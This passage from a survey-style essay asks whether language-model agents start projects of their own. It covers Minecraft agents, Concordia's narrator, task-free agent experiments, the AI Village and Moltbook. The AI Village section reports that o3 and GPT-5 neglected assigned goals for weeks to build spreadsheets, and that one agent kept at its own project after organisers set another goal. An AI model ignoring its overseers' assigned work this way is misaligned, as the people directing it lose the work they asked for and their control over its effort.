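Google DeepMind gave its agents a much more specific aim. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents whose objective was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The instructions assigned no roles and contained no strategy, but stated that "the players decide how to share the work". The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

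Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Another, auratian, replied with a different plan within a minute, and the roles soon settled. One agent looked for food and supplies, another looked for diamonds, janesick made tools, and auratian prepared a portal to the next part of the game. These four discussed their roles openly, whereas Altera's agents had adjusted to summaries of what others were doing, but the line about sharing the work had already introduced the subject.

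Their roles were also more flexible than professions. The agent that started by gathering food later destroyed six of the ten crystals that kept restoring the dragon's health. The agents had general instructions to record unfinished tasks and next steps in memory so that they could keep track of longer work. These instructions partly served the same purpose as Altera's "keep the same subgoal" line, but they didn't tell an agent to stay in one role.

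The agents came up with substantial projects of their own within the aim they were assigned. To find the dragon's portal, janesick threw two objects that fly towards it, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 metres from the right room. Faldor and colleagues note that the model already had a great deal of information about Minecraft, and that they describe only one run. Since one supplied goal can lead to this much planning, a long and ingenious project is poor evidence that an agent chose its own aim.

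### Taking the shared goal away

None of these experiments removed the goal entirely. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), which presents the Minecraft software MINDcraft, mentions that users can prompt its agents for open-ended play instead of strict goals. It adds that large groups of agents given various motivations show signs of forming societies or cultures, but it reports no measurements and leaves the subject to future research.

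The closest thing to a test came by accident, when Faldor and colleagues left the session running for about another day after the Ender Dragon was dead. The four players had spent 27 hours planning, building and rescuing each other's belongings, and had run about 100 programs an hour. Once they had achieved the aim they had been given, they ran only 56 programs in the rest of the session. Faldor and colleagues don't describe what those programs did, or whether the software still encouraged the agents to look for work, so the drop may reflect the way the session was set up.

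## Whose initiative it is when a narrator decides what happens

When a Minecraft agent swings a pickaxe at a block, the game's code determines whether the block breaks. A text-only simulation has no such code, so something else has to decide whether an action succeeds and what follows from it. In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, a separate narrator driven by a language model decides. This narrator is called the game master, after the player who runs the story in Dungeons & Dragons.

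Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced the library in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Wang and colleagues later used it for the locked house where D2A's Alice spent her mornings. The game master is another possible source of a character's projects, because this narrator may write some of what the character "does".

### One turn

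A Concordia agent has a set of components and a long-term memory modelled on Smallville's. Each component holds a short statement about one aspect of the agent, such as "Alice is at work". Some components use the language model to update their statements from memory. Others, such as a hunger component that counts calories, run on ordinary code.

A turn then goes as follows.

1. The game master updates its own components, which cover matters such as where everyone is, and sends the acting agent whatever that agent is in a position to know.
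2. The software joins the agent's component statements into a prompt that ends with a question, for example what Alice would do in the next hour. The model's answer is an attempted action, such as making breakfast.
3. The game master receives the attempt, reasons about it and writes an event statement, which records what actually happened.
4. The game master updates any quantities that the experiment tracks, such as money or votes. It can stop an agent from spending more than it has.
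5. Agents that would have noticed the event receive an observation, which goes into their memories.

In symbols, where "~ p" means that the model samples a text given whatever stands after the bar:

attempt ~ p( · | agent's components)

event ~ p( · | game master's components, attempt)

Only the attempt has to pass from the first line to the second. The game master receives the agent's reasons for the attempt only if the designer arranges it.

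The library's examples show how much the second line can add. In one event statement, Alice goes to the grocery shop and meets Bob in the cereal aisle. If she only tried to go shopping, the game master added the meeting. In another, Bob calls Alice and she doesn't respond. Unless a component passed the call to Alice's agent, the game master decided that she wouldn't respond.

### What a person such as this does

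Vezhnevets and colleagues take their theory of action from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as if answering three questions. What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? In one of the library's examples, four friends are in a snowed-in pub, and two of them are in a dispute over a crashed car. The agents consist only of components for these three questions.

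Rational agents are usually described as assigning a value to each possible outcome and picking the action that leads to the best one. Concordia agents have no such values and do not compare imagined futures. A goal such as making money may appear in the answer to the third question, but it comes with the role and the situation, and it can change when they do.

On this theory, the question of whether a character has a private, lasting aim hardly arises. The theory explains Isabella's steady work on her party much as the story view does, because at each prompt, sending out invitations is what a café owner with a party coming up would do. According to the theory, people also come to know what they like by reasoning that they do something often and so must like it. Smallville's reflections included much the same inference about Klaus and his research.

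Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) apply the same account to people in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, so it isn't meant to describe a shortcoming of simulated characters. They model people as having something like a language model in their brains that completes patterns. They judge this model of people by its usefulness and don't claim that it describes how humans really are.

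A 2026 restatement, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, describes how memories that people retrieve often gradually become part of the pattern-completing network itself. A pianist of thirty years, for example, may no longer need any reminder to practise. Most simulated characters lack this process. Concordia's designers can retrain the underlying model, but agents commonly share one fixed model, so any difference between agents' aims has to be in their text.

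The theory describes the software well, but it mostly leaves open whose initiative it is. If an agent acts as a person of its kind would, it matters a great deal who wrote its answer to "What kind of person am I?" Designers can also add the calculation that the theory leaves out. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), the researchers gave some Concordia agents a lasting aim by adding a component that prompted the model for the best strategy for maximising long-term earnings.

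### Where an aim can enter

| Place | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise and roles | Designer | Two characters run for mayor |
| Backstory | Model, before the run, from facts and traits the designer chose | A formative memory from childhood |
| Menu of actions | Usually the designer | Steak for dinner, yes or no |
| Attempt | Model, writing as the agent | Alice makes breakfast |
| Event statement | Model, writing as the game master | Alice meets Bob at the shop |

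The mayoral candidates come from an example set in an invented town called Riverbend. A third character is trying to ruin one candidate's reputation with disinformation, and the last two have no particular agenda except to vote. Those two would be the best characters to check for a project of their own.

The software starts from an age, a gender and some traits, such as "very rude", and the model turns these into a backstory and then into memories from different ages. An agent can therefore begin with an ambition that no designer wrote or read. That ambition is still part of the persona because it existed before the run, so a project based on it is not self-initiated.

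The software can request an answer as free text, a number or a choice from a list, and the format affects how much initiative an agent can take. An agent that picks from a list can't propose its own action. Free text leaves more room, though an agent asked about the next hour tends to describe only an hour of activity.

Even when a character freely chooses what to attempt, its choice depends heavily on the designer's wording. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The study gave two agents matched versions of a strategic persona that differed only in presentation. The cooperation rate was 98.2% with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one.

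### A promise that nobody attempted

In this invented turn, Nora is a baker in a village where a storm has damaged the footbridge.

| Step | Text | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A storm has damaged the footbridge. | Designer |
| Attempt | Nora tells her customers that the bridge is closed. | Model, as Nora |
| Event statement | Nora tells her customers that the bridge is closed. They are worried, and she promises to organise a collection for repairs. | Model, as game master |
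| Nora's new memory | Nora promised to organise a collection for the bridge. | Model, as game master |
| Next attempt | Nora asks Felix to put a collection box in his pub. | Model, as Nora |

The game master's job is to supply consequences, such as the customers' worry, but it also decided for Nora that she would make the promise. At the next turn, her memory of the promise helps answer what kind of person she is and what situation she is in, which makes asking Felix for help the appropriate thing to do.

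A human player in the same position could object that her character had agreed to nothing, but Nora's agent can rely only on its record, in which Nora agreed.

Nora did not start the collection project, but someone reading only the event statements would credit all of it to her. The project also passes the test that no persona, seed, goal or instruction from people mentions a collection. For simulations with a narrator, the definition of a self-initiated project must therefore require that the aim appear in one of the agent's own attempts or plans before it appears in an event statement.

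Such additions could matter even if they were rare. Suppose five agents each act once an hour for 16 hours, producing 80 events a day. If in 5% of these events the game master adds a decision the agent didn't attempt, there will be four such decisions a day, any of which could grow into a project.

### How much the menu and the narrator determined

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, used Concordia to test whether agents act on what other people believe. They ran 200 short two-character simulations with GPT-4o-mini. In a typical one, a character asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. The right response depends on who knows about the handle. If the speaker doesn't know, the listener should explain that the window won't open.

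The listener's only contribution was to choose from four actions, which the researchers had taken from the different versions of the scenario. Accuracy was low throughout, and spelling out what each character knew about the other's beliefs did not consistently help.

The game master then wrote how each action affected the characters. The same model rated how well these effects fitted the original scenario and the action, and its average ratings never exceeded 2.11 out of 5. Two human annotators checked the ratings. In one case, the game master's notes included a character's belief about his sister, but the game master left it out when condensing the action into an event statement. The effects it wrote next no longer reflected what the character believed.

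Here the narrator dropped the context that made an action intelligible, whereas in Nora's case it added an aim. An agent's project could be lost in the same way if the event statements recorded the agent's actions but not their purpose. The study used one small model from 2024, so a stronger narrator may well drop less context.

Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, gave the game master a larger part. Six characters, three expert builders and three novices, could trade wood, stone and iron, build houses, and sell either houses or building skills. The game master also set their taxes, aiming at either equality or productivity. Depending on the form of government, the characters decided individually how to invest their taxes, the game master counted their votes, or the game master decided by itself.

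When the game master's criterion was equality, the characters seemed to build slightly more houses and trade slightly more skills under the government in which it decided alone. When the criterion was productivity, they seemed to build and trade most where individuals decided. Dizaji presents the work as exploratory and ran each of the six combinations only once, so the pattern could be chance. At most, the criterion affected how much the characters did of each activity, because Dizaji had chosen the activities.

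*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of Concordia agents. The test kept the scenarios fixed and varied the agents. Twenty-five teams wrote agents for a contest with five kinds of scenario, including haggling over fruit, a strike and an alliance between villages threatened by raiders. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2, and the organisers gave each character a life history that the teams had not seen.

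Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five did significantly better than the baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Scores varied widely between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one. Common failures included losing track of the goal.

The scenarios supplied these goals, and the agents contributed their conduct within a role. For example, Maeve, a fruit seller, said she had paid two coins for each apple, then lowered her price from one and a half coins to one and a quarter. The scores don't measure that conduct alone, because a language model assigned them based on the outcomes the game master had written. A poor score could come from a bad attempt, an unhelpful narrator or a mistaken judge.

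Some researchers restrict the narrator on purpose. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) recreates psychology experiments as a series of scenes, each with a fixed place, cast and set of events. The characters can describe their intentions freely, but the game master keeps the results within the experimental procedure. A character is therefore unlikely to acquire a stray project like Nora's, and equally unlikely to carry out a project it came up with itself.

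### From neutral referee to narrative director

Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) present the library's second version in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*. The game master, like the characters, is now built from interchangeable components. A designer can let it invent freely, hold it to hard-coded rules, or combine the two. It can also set the order in which characters act, and a character can't start anything without a turn.

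According to the 2025 paper, the game master generates every part of the story that the characters' voluntary actions don't directly determine. By that rule, Nora's promise was an error, because promising is a voluntary action. But where the narrator is free to invent, the rule works only to the extent that the model follows it.

For some uses, a designer may not want it to hold strictly. The paper distinguishes people who want a fair test of AI systems, people who want a realistic model of society and people who want a good story. For people who want a good story, the game master can act as a "narrative director", making one character the antagonist and telling that character in advance what will happen in the third act. The antagonist's scheme could then come from the director's notes, even if it seems to be the character's own.

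The 2023 paper also lists a planned feature called keyframes, which would keep a simulation on topic by making agents' actions consistent with a chosen future event. Even what an agent attempts could then serve an ending that the designer had already picked.

None of these studies changed only the narrator's style and tracked the effect on the characters' projects. Dizaji's comparison of two tax criteria comes closest. The modular design should make a proper test fairly easy, especially with snapshots, another planned feature that would let researchers save a simulation and resume it later. Researchers could save a village just after Nora's attempt and continue it with three game masters: one that records only whether attempts succeed, one with the ordinary prompt, and a narrative director. If collections, festivals and campaigns multiplied only under the director, the director would be the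 better explanation for them.

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that interaction rules, turn order and the information agents start with can dominate a simulation's results. That is a reason to vary these as well as the narrator in such a test. Changing the turn order, for example, would show whether some characters appear enterprising because they usually act first.

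### Can a log show who started it?

A separate narrator is useful because it makes this kind of question answerable. When one model writes a whole scene, it puts the characters' decisions and their consequences in the same paragraph, and nothing records which came from whom. Concordia produces the character's attempt and the narrator's event statement as separate texts.

Vezhnevets and colleagues describe an audit that uses the record each run leaves of every agent's component statements and the action that followed. An auditor first checks whether the action was reasonable given the statements. If not, the auditor attributes the fault to the language model. Otherwise, the auditor looks for the action's source in the components. They propose this mainly for AI assistants that misbehave, but it would work equally well for tracing where a character's project came from.

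The characters and the narrator are not fully separate, because the same model often writes both. In the attitude-change study, Gemma 2 wrote for both the characters and the game master. If a model tends to write stories about community fund-raising, it may propose a collection as Nora in one run and as the narrator in the next. The log would correctly list these proposals under different parts of the software, but both would come from the model's habits.

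*Too Human to Model* (2025) objects more generally that simulations of this kind produce masses of text that distract from causes. This seems right about large patterns, such as why a town changed its mind, because thousands of entries might be relevant and a researcher can't easily isolate one. The amount of text is less of a problem when tracing the origin of a single project. An auditor can find out who started Nora's collection by searching for its first mention and reading the attempt just before it.

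## What agents do when nobody gives them a task

If projects come from personas, seeds and goals, agents without any of these should do very little or behave at random. Several researchers have tried to remove the agents' aims, but none could do so completely. Even a very short prompt suggests some aim, so the results depend heavily on the few words that remain.

### Eighteen runs by six models

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider ran six models from 2025 three times each. The agents had no persona, simulated world or other characters to talk to. They could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave short replies. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the software started the next cycle with that note and everything the agent had written before.

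None of the agents did nothing, and their activity was far from random.

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Projects lasting several cycles | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experiments on their own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Theories about their own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one of the o3 runs, the agent began by reviewing what it knew about how ants find food by following chemical trails. It then proposed a search algorithm with "negative pheromones" that repel instead of attract, wrote it out in pseudocode and analysed a simple case with two paths. It also wrote a Python program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code step by step in text and found four bugs. Nobody had mentioned ants or algorithms, which makes this a better candidate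 for a self-initiated project than anything in Smallville.

The pattern clearly depended on the model. If every run fell into the three patterns at the overall rates, regardless of model, three runs of one model would match with a probability of (7/18)³ + (4/18)³ + (7/18)³, or 13%. Three or more of the six models would be unanimous only about 3% of the time. However, Szeider set the models to vary their output very little, which makes repeated runs more alike. The unanimous results show what each model was most likely to do, but are weaker evidence of what else it might have done.

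### What the prompt invited

The prompt was short, and several of its phrases could have encouraged what followed.

| Wording | What it may have encouraged |
|---|---|
| "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" | Investigating something |
| "You have no external task and can do what you want." | Any activity at all |
| "You exist in cycles" | Writing about its own existence |
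| "a private note to yourself in the next cycle" | Plans that continue from cycle to cycle |
| "you must proactively choose what to explore" | Starting something at once |

The rest of the prompt described the memory database and the operator, warned the agent not to mistake an operator's message for its instructions, and included "Enjoy!" just before the technical details.

This prompt allows an agent to do anything except wait. The loop also encourages activity, because the software starts another cycle whatever the agent does and provides a template for reflection and planning. The prompt and the loop can largely explain why every agent was busy, but not why o3 designed an algorithm while Opus wrote about identity, since both had the same prompt and loop.

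The operator's replies also influenced some runs. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator told it that the experiment was meant to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. An Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of its conversation with the operator, who replied, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal". The agent concluded that being finite gives things meaning. Sonnet and Opus sent the operator about eight messages per run, GPT-5 about two and o3 fewer than one, so the agents that wrote most about themselves also tended to have more human replies to build on. Those replies may have encouraged them to write about themselves, but an agent writing about its own nature also has more reason to question the operator.

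### When freedom leads to very little

A much larger experiment had nearly the opposite result. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders of invented public-service records, such as the papers for a city's participatory budget. The records contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision. In 1,800 runs the prompt set no task, and one version was "Do what you want."

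The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80.3% they wrote nothing and carried on until they ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same files. They could have ended the run with a "finish" command but seldom did. When asked instead for a short summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs. Agents in an almost empty folder produced something in 16.0% of runs, so having real work in front of them made little difference.

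A continuous loop kept these agents active for up to 50 turns without giving most of them anything to do, which suggests that a loop alone is not enough to generate projects.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. All three of its runs for Szeider turned into sustained inquiries. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, it produced something in 32.2% of runs with the public-service records and 10.7% with the emptier folder. The measures differ because Kozachek and Srivastava did not count reflection as a product. Still, a prompt about exploration and notes to oneself probably leads to more activity than "Do what you want."

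In almost a third of the recorded open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. The agents had no way to contact a user, so those that would have asked for work appear in the figures as idle. One would also expect models trained as assistants to wait for instructions.

Most of the ten models were small or fairly old. *Is this machine playing?* gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The software opened each session with "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Over 30 hours, the 13 agents built towers, climbed hills and tested how far they could throw things. One laid the ring flat on a high ledge as a basketball hoop, and another hopped around a circle of blocks without touching the ground. A file described the agents as curious and easily bored, but removing it did not clearly narrow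 their activities.

How much the agents played also depended on the model. A language-model judge scored their first ten hours for signs of play, such as inventing rules or pretending that a block was a bowling pin. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Even the Opus agents sometimes stopped playing. One finished a spiral galaxy made of blocks, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and answered each prompt to continue with a single full stop.

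### Memory as a list of finished work

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed an agent to invent its own tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and could read and write files and keep notes from one run to the next. Without user requests, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute them to the model's training data.

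The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or stored the result without the task that led to it, and then set itself the same task in the next run. The researchers got the most varied tasks by encouraging it to record the task, the action and the outcome together.

Memory here mostly ruled out what an agent had already done. Suppose a model has eight favourite exercises and picks one at random in each of eight runs. Without a record, it will complete about 5.3 different ones on average (8 × (1 − (7/8)⁸)). With a perfect record and an instruction to avoid repeats, it will complete all eight. The model with the record looks more inventive, although it chooses from the same list.

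An island agent used its memory in much the same way. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it reviewed its earlier drawings, chose a shape it had not yet drawn, and drew it on the ground with blocks. After drawing an anchor, it drew a sailboat to go with it.

But memory also contributed some of the content in the sailboat example, and it contributed more for other agents on the island. One discovered that throwing the rock hard produced extra blocks, and later used them to spell its name. Another started with throwing and catching, and over many sessions developed its own version of juggling. A stored discovery can therefore make a new project possible. The evidence that memory only prevents repetition comes mainly from one small model doing programming exercises.

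### Fixed choices and removable restraints

*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes the clearest case of a fixed preference. Ou gave coding agents an empty computer and let them decide what to build over 42 rounds. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app. Ou restarted the experiment several times on a fresh machine, and the theme stayed the same every time, although the programming language sometimes changed.

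Ou also compared runs with and without an instruction telling Claude to spend roughly 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring. Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation without the instruction, but moved on to more advanced mathematics when given it. The subject of the project stayed the same. Ou's essay is informal and doesn't give the number of restarts, but its results fit the differences between models that Szeider found.

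A prompt can also make agents take less initiative. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents used OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals as well as when someone writes to it. OpenClaw's default prompt described a personal assistant and included the sentence "You have no independent goals". For the first weeks, the agents mostly answered messages.

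The researchers then removed those lines and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Spontaneous messages, meaning those sent when nobody had written for 15 minutes, rose steeply. One agent later composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another published a book of its essays, which a stranger bought for $5. Masumori and colleagues changed other parts of the system during the same period and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the behavior emerged on its own or came from the new description. Their result suggests that some agents may be quiet because their instructions tell them to be.

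### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village provides a longer record. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, started it in April 2025 with four agents, each with its own computer and access to the internet and a group chat. Organisers usually set the goal, such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, counts 27 agents that work eight hours a day and can choose their own goals every few weeks.

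AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week in which agents could choose what to do. One played the number puzzle 2048 and another wrote a newsletter, but the agents spent most of their time documenting supposed faults in their computers that were probably their own mistakes. Later invitations to choose their own activities came with conditions.

| Free week | Organisers' conditions | Some of the agents' choices |
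|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No documents, spreadsheets or bug reports | Computer-generated art, a bot that fetches NASA pictures, an archive of AI papers |
| December 2025 | Something entirely new; clearing inboxes as an optional extra | An activity dashboard, philosophical letters, clearing inboxes |
| February 2026 | Something new; no sleeping, waiting or monitoring | A history of the village, a handbook, 52 essays |

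The agents varied in how long they kept to their choices. In AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 made art all week. Claude Opus 4.1 compared online learning platforms for two days, then switched to a document on AI ethics despite the ban on documents. OpenAI's o3 worked on its NASA bot throughout and was still repairing it the following week, after the organisers had assigned a different goal. The free weeks lasted only about five days, so it is unclear when the other agents would have stopped. A language model wrote the published summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.

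Human chat influenced the agents less over time. According to the organisers' review of 2025 on the AI Village blog, outsiders could write to the agents until partway through a contest to run merchandise shops that summer. All the weeks in the table came later, but the organisers still had considerable influence. In AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), two Gemini agents spent the start of their free week cataloguing supposed computer faults. The next day an organiser explained that most were the agents' own errors, and they dropped the project. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 could do anything, and they chose to clear their inboxes just after the organiser suggested it. In AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), the instruction not to sleep or wait makes that week's very large output less surprising.

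The best evidence that agents pursue aims nobody gave them comes from weeks when they had assigned goals. The AI Village review reports that o3 and GPT-5 neglected those goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. They did this despite instructions to do something else, so the habit is hard to attribute to the prompt. It could come from the model or from the agent's memory file. The village can't distinguish the two because it runs only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory, and never starts a second copy to see whether it develops the same habit.

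### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026, and agents there soon founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and people could prompt their agents to post at any time.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate prompted posts from unprompted ones by their timing. Agents on the forum normally woke on a schedule, every four hours or more. A human's request could arrive at any moment and break the rhythm. Li measured the regularity of each agent's posts with the coefficient of variation:

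CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classified agents by how much the time between their posts varied, measured by the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of 0.18, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 3.7 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.2. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

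Li also traced six widely reported themes to their earliest posts, and none came from a clearly regular poster. The first Crustafarian post came from an irregular poster. The habit of writing about "my human" echoed topic suggestions in the forum's instructions for agents.

The percentages are less reliable than the case against the headlines. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only half the time, at random, will have a CoV of about √(1 − 0.5) = 0.71, too high to count as autonomous. The forum's 44-hour shutdown could also make a perfectly regular agent count as human-influenced if the calculation includes it, since twenty gaps of 4 hours and one of 48 give a CoV of about 1.5. Li has no sample of posts known to be prompted or unprompted to check the method against, and 82% of the agents posted too rarely to classify.

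A regular rhythm also can't show that an agent's aim was its own, even if Li's method shows that nobody requested a particular post at the time. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that determine a Moltbook agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. An agent could post about religion every four hours, without anyone prompting it, because its owner had described it as a prophet.

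### Disposition, prompt or initiative

These findings suggest that a disposition fixed in training best explains what kind of thing an agent chooses to do. Given the same prompt, GPT-5 built things and Opus 4.1 philosophised. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, the models that produced the most in one environment also tended to produce the most in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The prompt seems to matter more for whether an agent starts anything.

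Both explanations allow for self-initiation in a modest sense. Training and a prompt about exploration led o3 to the ant algorithm, but no person had given it that aim, and it worked on the algorithm for most of the run. The Game of Life meets the same definition but is a weaker example, because Claude would apparently have built it on any empty computer.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the model, the prompt and the agent's history independently. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world, varies the prompt in a useful way. Its default instructions give agents "no set goal" but suggest that they explore, survive, cooperate, compete or fight. Another version leaves out the motivational text, and a third encourages creativity. Researchers could add a fourth that says doing nothing is acceptable.

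Szeider has already used a method that could test the effect of an agent's history, though he used it for another purpose. After the tenth cycle, he replaced the model behind each agent but kept the agent's record, then had the new model rate how much conscious experience it had, from 1 to 10. Grok's average rating was 1.0 with its own records and 9.3 with Sonnet's. A record can evidently change what a model writes about itself.

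The same swap could test where projects come from if the runs continued afterward. Suppose GPT-5 inherited Opus's notes on identity. Its own disposition would be the stronger influence if it soon went back to building software, and the notes would be the stronger influence if it carried on with the philosophy. The copy-and-delete test described for Klaus's advice evening would also work with a discovery, such as the rock that produces blocks.

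## How long the projects last: abandoned plans, loops and drift

The o3 agent that designed an ant-inspired algorithm had to stick with the project for only ten cycles. In a simulation that runs for weeks, an agent has many more chances to lose track of a project, get stuck on one step or let the project turn into something else.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defines goal persistence as keeping an objective in force until the agent completes it, revises it or lets it expire, so a project can end and still count as a lasting aim. *Proactive AI* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Michael Bratman and his co-authors treated plans as partial commitments, which spare an agent from deciding everything afresh. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque then worked out when a change of belief allows an agent to drop a goal. By these standards, Isabella did nothing wrong when she postponed her party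 because of swine flu. She would have failed if she had still been inviting guests the day after the party, even though she would have looked persistent.

Projects can fail to last in three ways, which the table illustrates with invented versions of Isabella's party.

| Failure | How it arises | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | The aim doesn't reach the prompt, or other things in the prompt crowd it out | After a busy morning, Isabella stops inviting people |
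| Loop | The agent's own output returns as a reason to repeat it | She orders balloons every hour because her memories are full of balloon orders |
| Drift | Small changes enter memory and influence later ones | The party becomes a networking evening, then a business meeting |

### Abandonment

In Smallville, a character's aim can be left out of the prompt because other memories score higher. Even when the prompt includes the aim, the character can follow the day's schedule instead. This may have happened to the four characters who liked the idea of the party but never planned to go.

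An aim can lose its influence even while it is still in the prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the model gives the opening instructions less weight as the conversation grows. Smallville partly avoids this by assembling a new prompt for each decision, but the character then depends on the memory search.

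*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* measured how quickly its 50 agents, which could message anyone, stopped talking to one another. Each hour, a pair that had recently started talking had a 56.5% chance of falling silent, and a silent pair had only a 1.4% chance of resuming. At that rate, about 29% of silent pairs would talk again within a day (1 − 0.986²⁴). Pairs that had kept in touch for seven hours in a row usually continued. Contact made further contact more likely, much as retrieving a Smallville memory makes it easier to retrieve again. Losing touch isn't necessarily a failure, since nobody had told these agents to stay in contact.

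Coding agents are much better at keeping to a goal that people gave them. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, with around a thousand model calls per game, while software repeatedly condensed the contents of their prompts. None lost track of the game. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but it stayed on the goal throughout. Nearly all the work outside the plan still served the game, and it usually arose because the task had grown since the agent wrote the plan.

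A current model can therefore keep an assigned aim for hours, and departing from a plan is different from abandoning a project. The half-built game probably helped, because it was a reminder that didn't require a memory search. Isabella's intention had no such reminder until she put up decorations. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds much stronger public evidence that agents can complete bounded episodes than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

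### Loops

Altera's *Project Sid* gives an example of how agents get stuck. Someone asks a simulated villager what it is eating, and the model makes up the answer "a bagel". The answer goes into later prompts as evidence that the villager has food, so the villager stops looking for any. Such errors can also spread to other agents. In the paper's pickaxe example, the agent who hears "Sure thing!" might try to mine with a pickaxe it never received.

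Even rare errors add up if nothing removes them. If each statement an agent made about itself had an independent 1% chance of being false (an invented figure), the chance of at least one false statement in 100 would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Altera's remedy was an "action awareness" module, which compares the expected result of an action with what happened in the game. Agents with the module collected more kinds of items than those without it. Altera's 500-agent run still produced the "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", a habit that recurs in many agents' goals and is easy to mistake for a project.

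Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents copy their own past output. When a new task resembled a stored one, the new output tended to resemble the stored output, even when the stored output was wrong. An agent that answered questions about health records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory of 100 examples. Its accuracy fell to 13.0% when it stored everything it did and rose to 38.9% when it stored only correct answers. Smallville is closer to storing everything, and its software couldn't filter memories for correctness in the same way because a character's day has no answer key.

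Deleting a bad memory may not end a loop either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken lesson leads to mistaken actions, and how the record of those actions can lead the model to draw the same lesson again. The same could happen with reflections in Smallville. If someone deleted the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated to his research, the memory stream would still contain his hours in the library, and the next reflection would probably restore the conclusion. We would probably call this commitment in Klaus's case. But the same feedback can maintain a worthwhile project or a mistake, so we also need to know whether the repeated actions make progress.

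Characters' projects often don't last in long simulations. *E2SIM* tracked exact repeats of actions over eight weeks of simulated time. Repeats stayed at around 1 to 3% in the full system, but reached roughly 35 to 60% in the later weeks in most of the simpler versions, where a model wrote the actions directly from a prompt. Every version started many new activities in the first week, so a two-day run like Smallville's might have missed the difference.

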